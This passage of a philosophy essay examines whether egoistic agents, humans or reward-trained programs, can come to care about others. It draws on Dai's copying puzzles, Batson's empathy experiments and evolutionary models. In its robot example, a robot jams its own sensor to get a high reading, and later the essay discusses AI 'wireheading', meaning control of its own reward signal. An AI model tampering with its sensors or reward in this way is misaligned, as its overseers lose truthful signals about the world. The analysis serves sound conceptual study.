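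More importantly, Occam's razor helps us choose between hypotheses, and a preference isn't a hypothesis. Someone who likes only blue cheese has a more complicated taste in cheese than someone who likes every kind, but he isn't making a mistake. Simplicity would count in favour of impartiality if we were looking for the truth about what matters, but a self-indexed Smith may only be trying to get what he wants.

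### What happens when an egoist is copied

Dai raises a different problem for selfish values. Suppose a machine is about to copy Smith, and one of the two copies will then have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, Smith has an equal chance of finding himself in either position. He can work out what each policy is worth to him:

$$\text{Keep the 1 unit:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$$

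$$\text{Give the 2 units:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 1$$

So Smith wants the choosing copy to be generous. But that copy will be an egoist who feels only his own pleasure, so he will keep the 1 unit. If Smith foresees this, he has a selfish reason to change his values before he enters the machine.

People can't copy themselves, but Dai thinks a similar problem arises whenever selfish values depend on what an agent has observed. He describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

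- Its values may depend only on its own perceptions, for example on how much pleasure it feels.
- Its values may include a fixed and detailed description of one individual, whose welfare it promotes.
- It may begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

Dai finds that agents of the first and third kinds would want to change themselves. He tests them with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for, say, \$100. If it lands heads, he gives you \$10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth \$4,950 on average. After you see tails, paying only costs you money, so these two agents refuse, even though they would have preferred before the toss to be agents that pay.

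An agent of the second kind has no such problem, because its values never change. If it has copies that both fit the description, it will care about both and give away the 2 units. But humans can't have begun this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. Dai suggests that we may be agents of the first or third kind, or that we may once have been and have since become agents of the second kind.

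An unstable agent could *freeze* its values by writing a description of itself into them, and it would then remain selfish. A person might instead decide that changing his values in response to what he observed had been a mistake, and *rewind* them to what they were before. An agent of the third kind that rewound its values to the beginning would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether we should freeze our values or rewind them.

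These cases are awkward for an egoist who wants to approve of his own values at all times. They show that he may sometimes do better by binding himself in advance, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. But the Smith who enters the copying machine wants to be generous only to his copies, because he expects to be one of them. He has no such reason to be generous to Jones.

Rewinding would lead further, because an agent that doesn't yet know which individual it is can't favour itself. That agent is in much the same position as Harsanyi's observer, and Smith can make the same objection. He knows who he is, and he was never an agent that cared about everyone and gradually learned not to. Even if he had been, he would need a reason to prefer the values he had when he knew least about himself.

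## Can a reward that only the agent receives produce concern for others?

An egoist's values might also change through experience. Suppose Smith starts out caring only about himself, and Jones thanks him warmly whenever he shouts a warning about the stove. After a few years, Smith may want Jones's hand to be safe. But the thanks only ever made *Smith* feel good, so a sceptic may doubt that he has learned to care about anything else. At its strongest, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

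1. An agent learns only from its own pleasure, pain or other reward. Jones's burn can teach Smith nothing unless it makes a difference to what Smith feels.
2. So if an agent learns to help others, it does so because helping has brought it reward.
3. An agent that helps because helping has brought it reward is helping as a means to reward.
4. So whatever a learning agent does for others is a means to its own reward.

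Hobbes held a similar view, claiming that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). The argument looks even stronger for reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in a textbook that such a program's sole objective is to "maximize the total reward it receives in the long run" (quoted in Roff's *Expected Utilitarianism*, 2020).

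The conclusion is a form of psychological egoism. In *Does Psychological Egoism Entail Ethical Egoism?*, Tilley (2022) sets aside the strong version, on which people do only what they believe is in their *best* interest. Attributing that version to egoists would be unfair, because people often take an immediate benefit without asking whether something else would be better for them. The sceptic needs only the weaker claim that every ultimate desire is for some personal benefit.

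### How a desire arose and what it is for

Step 3 confuses the cause of a desire with its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism imagines an egoist who says that infants have only self-regarding desires, learn that helping others satisfies those desires, and in time come to help for its own sake. Even if the soldier who throws himself on a grenade grew up this way, he wants to save the others. He might never have wanted this if helping had not once benefited him, but that doesn't make his own benefit what he wants. Butler's point about who has a desire therefore also applies to how the desire arose.

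A desire is instrumental if a person has it because she thinks satisfying it will get her something else she wants. If she wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street, she will want to go to Main Street, and she will lose interest when she hears the café has closed. An ultimate desire does not depend on such a belief. Past rewards can give someone an ultimate desire, as long as she doesn't keep it only because she expects more rewards.

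An egoist could reply that people soon stop caring about others when caring no longer benefits them. According to the entry on egoism, nobody has produced good evidence for this. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show that they had cared only for the sake of the benefit. A man may stop caring about a friend who has neglected him for years, but it doesn't follow that he only cared about the attention.

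The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that origins matter more than this. They call a desire for another's good "classical" altruism only if it did not come from an evolutionarily selfish mechanism, and they count learning from reward as such a mechanism. A desire for another's good that someone learned through reward is still altruistic in their view, but "non-classical". So they agree with the sceptic that the desire has an egoistic source, but they do not accept that its object is the agent's own reward.

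Some evidence from small children suggests that helping isn't always a way of getting a reward. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an experimenter has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. There is also some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help later. If they had been helping for rewards, we might expect the opposite. However, adults may have praised these children for helping before, and the children may have hoped for approval.

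### Three robots

Suppose three robots, Ada, Ben and Cal, each work alongside another robot called Dot. Engineers train them with different rewards:

- Ada's reward is its own battery level, $b$.
- Ben's reward is Dot's actual battery level, $d$.
- Cal's reward is the level that Cal's own sensor reports for Dot, $s$.

Dot never receives any of these rewards. Assume for now that each robot comes to value exactly what its reward measures:

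$$V_{\text{Ada}} = b, \qquad V_{\text{Ben}} = d, \qquad V_{\text{Cal}} = s.$$

Each robot has 80 per cent of its charge left, and Dot has 20. Each robot can do nothing, give Dot 30 points of charge, or use 1 point to jam its own sensor so that it always reads 100.

| | Own battery | Dot's battery | Sensor reading | Who chooses this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 80 | 20 | 20 | Ada |
| **Share charge** | 50 | 50 | 50 | Ben |
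| **Jam the sensor** | 79 | 20 | 100 | Cal |

If what is good for a robot is a full battery, Ada's value function is self-indexed. Ben's is not, because Ben's own condition doesn't appear in it. But Ben isn't impartial, since it would drain its own battery to keep Dot charged. An impartial robot would value something like $b + d$. Cal's sensor is part of Cal, so Cal's function ranks outcomes only by Cal's own condition, even though it seems to be about Dot. The function is self-indexed if high readings are good for Cal in the way pleasant experiences are good for a person.

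Ben and Cal behave alike while the sensor is accurate and nobody can tamper with it, but they differ once a reading can be false. Cal accepts a false reading, even if it knows that Dot is nearly flat, because its values don't include the reading's accuracy. Ben uses its sensor only to find out about Dot, so it has a reason to repair a jammed one. In a note about human desires in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) draw a similar distinction between getting what one desires and believing that one has got it. If the devil offered Cal the choice he offered Rawls's man going off to war, Cal would choose to hear good news while the family suffered.

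However, a robot may not come to value what its reward measures. Ben's reward might reach Ben through a cable from Dot's battery, for example. Ben could then learn to value either Dot's charge or the signal in the cable, and would behave the same way in both cases until the cable failed. Similarly, if Dot brings Ada spare batteries, Ada might learn to keep Dot running and continue after the deliveries stop. Ada would then value Dot's charge, although the engineers had only ever rewarded Ada for its own charge. We can't tell what an agent values just from who receives the reward or what the reward measures, so we need to see what the agent does when increasing its reward and benefiting the other require different actions.

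### Watching Elaine

People often feel distress when they see someone suffer. If they help only to relieve their own distress, they are like Cal, and any other way of relieving it should satisfy them equally. The American psychologist Daniel Batson tested this by giving people an easy way to escape the distress without helping.

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine perform a task while apparently receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were seeing her live on closed-circuit television, but she was working for the experimenters and the video was a recording. After two trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and an assistant asked whether the student might take her place.

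The experimenters told some students that they could go if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly Elaine's, with answers either very like or very unlike the student's own. People tend to feel more empathy for someone who resembles them. By "empathy" Batson meant feeling compassionate or tender towards the sufferer, which he distinguished from feeling upset or alarmed oneself. The table shows the percentage of students who agreed to take the shocks:

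| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy (unlike Elaine)** | 18 | 64 |
| **High empathy (like Elaine)** | 91 | 82 |

The low-empathy students behaved much as Cal would. They could see that Elaine was in pain, but seeing pain does not always move people to help, as the studies of psychopathy also suggest. Among the high-empathy students, being free to leave made almost no difference. There were only eleven students in each group, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. But Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that made escape easy in a different way and used a different person in need.

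The pattern changed when participants heard that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even people with high empathy then tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with real concern for Elaine, since a partial agent who gives her welfare some weight may accept a mild shock for her sake but refuse a more painful one.

An egoist can object that leaving the room doesn't stop a person from thinking about Elaine, so the high-empathy students may have expected to go on feeling bad unless they helped. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the sufferer out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people thought they could forget the sufferer fairly easily.

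Batson also tested explanations that appeal to reputation, guilt and the pleasure of having helped:

| Egoistic explanation | Test | Result for people with high empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of disapproval** | Let them refuse in secret | They still helped |
| **Fear of guilt** | Tell them that few others had volunteered | They still helped |
| **Pleasure in having helped** | Compare their moods when they helped and when nobody needed help any more | Their mood depended on whether there was still a need, not on whether they had met it |

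In the test for fear of disapproval, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend, and could then offer to spend time with her. Some returned their answers in sealed envelopes, knowing that Janet would never learn of a refusal. Those who had imagined how Janet felt offered her more time than those who had read her notes objectively, whether or not anyone would know their decision.

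Another objection is that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the sufferer, so that helping Elaine feels like helping oneself. In 1997 a group led by the psychologist Robert Cialdini asked people how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the person in need, and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best represented the relationship. These ratings seemed to explain helping better than empathy did. Batson's group found faults in the method, corrected them, and again found that empathy clearly played a part. In any case, feeling close to Elaine is different from believing that one *is* Elaine. The philosopher Joshua May observes that anyone who really believed he had two separate bodies would be delusional. A woman who saves for the old age of a sister she feels close to is still looking after someone else.

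In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping in a much larger, preregistered study with 680 online participants. The link is therefore less likely to be an accident of small samples, but the study doesn't establish why people with more empathy help.

The entry on egoism calls Batson's results "very bad news for psychological egoism". That seems fair, since one real exception would refute the theory. But the experiments don't rule out every egoistic explanation. A religious student might have believed that God could read a sealed envelope and would punish her for refusing. The experiments also don't show that the helpers wanted Elaine's good for its own sake. Some may have helped to be fair, to follow a social norm or out of habit. These motives wouldn't be egoistic, since someone who acts fairly for the sake of fairness isn't pursuing her own welfare.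 So the experiments are stronger evidence against egoism than for altruism.

Egoists can retreat to a weaker view, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called "predominant egoism". On this view, people act unselfishly only rarely, usually when they give up little and others gain much, or for the sake of friends and family. Batson's results and the soldier's case are both consistent with this view.

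### What natural selection can favour

A trait spreads by natural selection only if its carriers leave more descendants, but this doesn't support the sceptic, because biologists don't use "altruism" in its ordinary sense. They call an organism altruistic if it reduces its own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, while increasing another's. A mother who wants her child to do well for the child's own sake is altruistic in the ordinary sense, but usually not in the biologist's sense, since the child is her descendant.

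Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that selection would probably favour parents who directly want their children to do well. An egoistic parent helps a crying child only if her belief that the child is in distress causes her pain, the pain is strong enough, and she believes that helping is the best way to end it. To use an invented figure, if each condition holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she helps about 86 per cent of the time. A parent who directly wants her child to do well doesn't depend on these conditions, and a parent with both motives can still act on one if the other fails.

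There are good objections to this argument. Selection doesn't always provide backups. For example, we each have only one liver. Selection also often works through feelings, as when fear makes us run from danger. Most importantly, a direct desire for the child's good might be too weak to get a tired parent out of bed. If that desire succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, the egoistic parent would be more reliable. Sober and Wilson therefore make it plausible that selection could produce parents who care about their children for the children's sake, but they don't show that it did.

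The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, reach a similar conclusion about people who need not be parent and child. In their model, people meet in pairs and act on their preferences, but only their own material payoffs determine how successfully those preferences spread. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be my payoff when I do $x$ and you do $y$. The preferences that selection favours have the form

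$$u(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1. The first term is my actual payoff. The second is what I would get if we both did what I do, which resembles Kant's test. If $k$ is 0, I care only about my actual payoff.

We can see how this works in a prisoner's dilemma. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, uses one in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. My utilities are then:

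| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | $2$ | $2k$ |
| **I defect** | $3-2k$ | $1$ |

If $k$ is 0, I do better by defecting whatever you do. If $k$ is greater than one half, I prefer to cooperate whatever you do.

Selection can favour the higher $k$ if people tend to meet others like themselves. Let $\sigma$ be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. A few cooperators in a population of defectors earn $2\sigma$ on average, while the defectors earn about 1. A few defectors among cooperators earn $3-2\sigma$, while the cooperators earn about 2. These are the figures in the table with $\sigma$ in place of $k$. So people whose $k$ equals $\sigma$ already prefer whatever would earn a rare newcomer the most, and newcomers can at best do as well as they do. If people meet entirely at random, $\sigma$ is 0 and selection favours pure self-interest.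 Alger and Weibull think such random meeting is unusual, because people often deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture.

Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers, these people do not need to recognise one another, because preferences are private in the model. Someone with $k$ above one half also cooperates even with a partner who is sure to defect, which a constrained maximiser would not do.

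It is less clear that such a person cares about others. The formula contains only my payoffs, one actual and one hypothetical. The function isn't self-indexed, because it can rank an outcome higher even though I fare worse in it, but what it adds to self-interest is closer to a principle than to sympathy. We couldn't tell the difference by watching this game, because a partial agent who gives your payoff a weight of $\alpha$ also cooperates whatever you do once $\alpha$ is greater than one half.

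*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the model's central result and a way to repair the result, but also shows that it fails if players can choose their acts at random. In that case, if any preference is stable, people who have it will behave like ordinary altruists. In both versions, selection acts only on people's own payoffs, yet it can favour preferences about something other than those payoffs.

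### Programs that learn from reward

Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish an artificial agent that seeks only to maximise its expected reward from one that values states of the world. The first kind may "wirehead", or take control of its own reward signal, much as Cal jams its sensor. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the reinforcement learners of their day were of this kind, but expected a future advanced AI to have goals about the world.

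But a program trained by reward need not aim at reward. Training changes the program so that it does more of what has earned reward, and Sutton and Barto's statement describes the standard for judging whether training has succeeded. The resulting program might represent the reward and pursue it, or it might pursue something that accompanied reward during training. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but a parent looking after a sick child is usually thinking about the child, not about leaving descendants.

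Roff compares reinforcement learners to utilitarians who judge each act by the pleasure it produces, and she denies that utilitarianism is a form of egoism. Both maximise something, but a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, while a learner that seeks only its own reward counts nobody else's. The person in her example, who jumps a queue because it would please him, sounds more like an egoist. Designers could base the reward on everyone's welfare, and a program that came to value what this reward measured would be impartial, even though only the program received the reward.

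An agent whose values are about other people might still not treat them well. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a very powerful machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. It does this in the easiest way, by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground, and hardly anyone would call it moral.

Earlier researchers had found that training a language model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, looked for the opposite effect. They trained a small model only to be helpful, then trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

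The researchers had a larger language model criticise and revise the safety answers to fit one of four sets of principles. Three came from consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth told the model to be subordinate to human beings. Under all four, narrow training made the model safer across a broad test. It also improved the model's answers in categories that the researchers had removed from its training. For example, the harassment models responded better to requests for help with weapons. The models also tended to endorse the ethical outlook behind their examples. A model with narrow consequentialist training, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones.

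This shows that training on one kind of case can affect other kinds, but it is only indirect evidence about concern. The models learned by imitating example answers, not from reward, and the tests measured whether they gave safe answers and which statements they endorsed. Four different outlooks all made the model safer, so we can't tell from a safe answer why the model gave it, just as we couldn't tell a student's motive from the decision to take Elaine's shocks. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads, and that later training brings out one of them. If so, any concern for others that a model shows may come more from the people who wrote the text than from the later training.

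Researchers could adapt Batson's easy-escape experiments to test whether a program trained by reward cares about people or only about its score. They would let it earn a high score without helping anyone and see whether it still helped.
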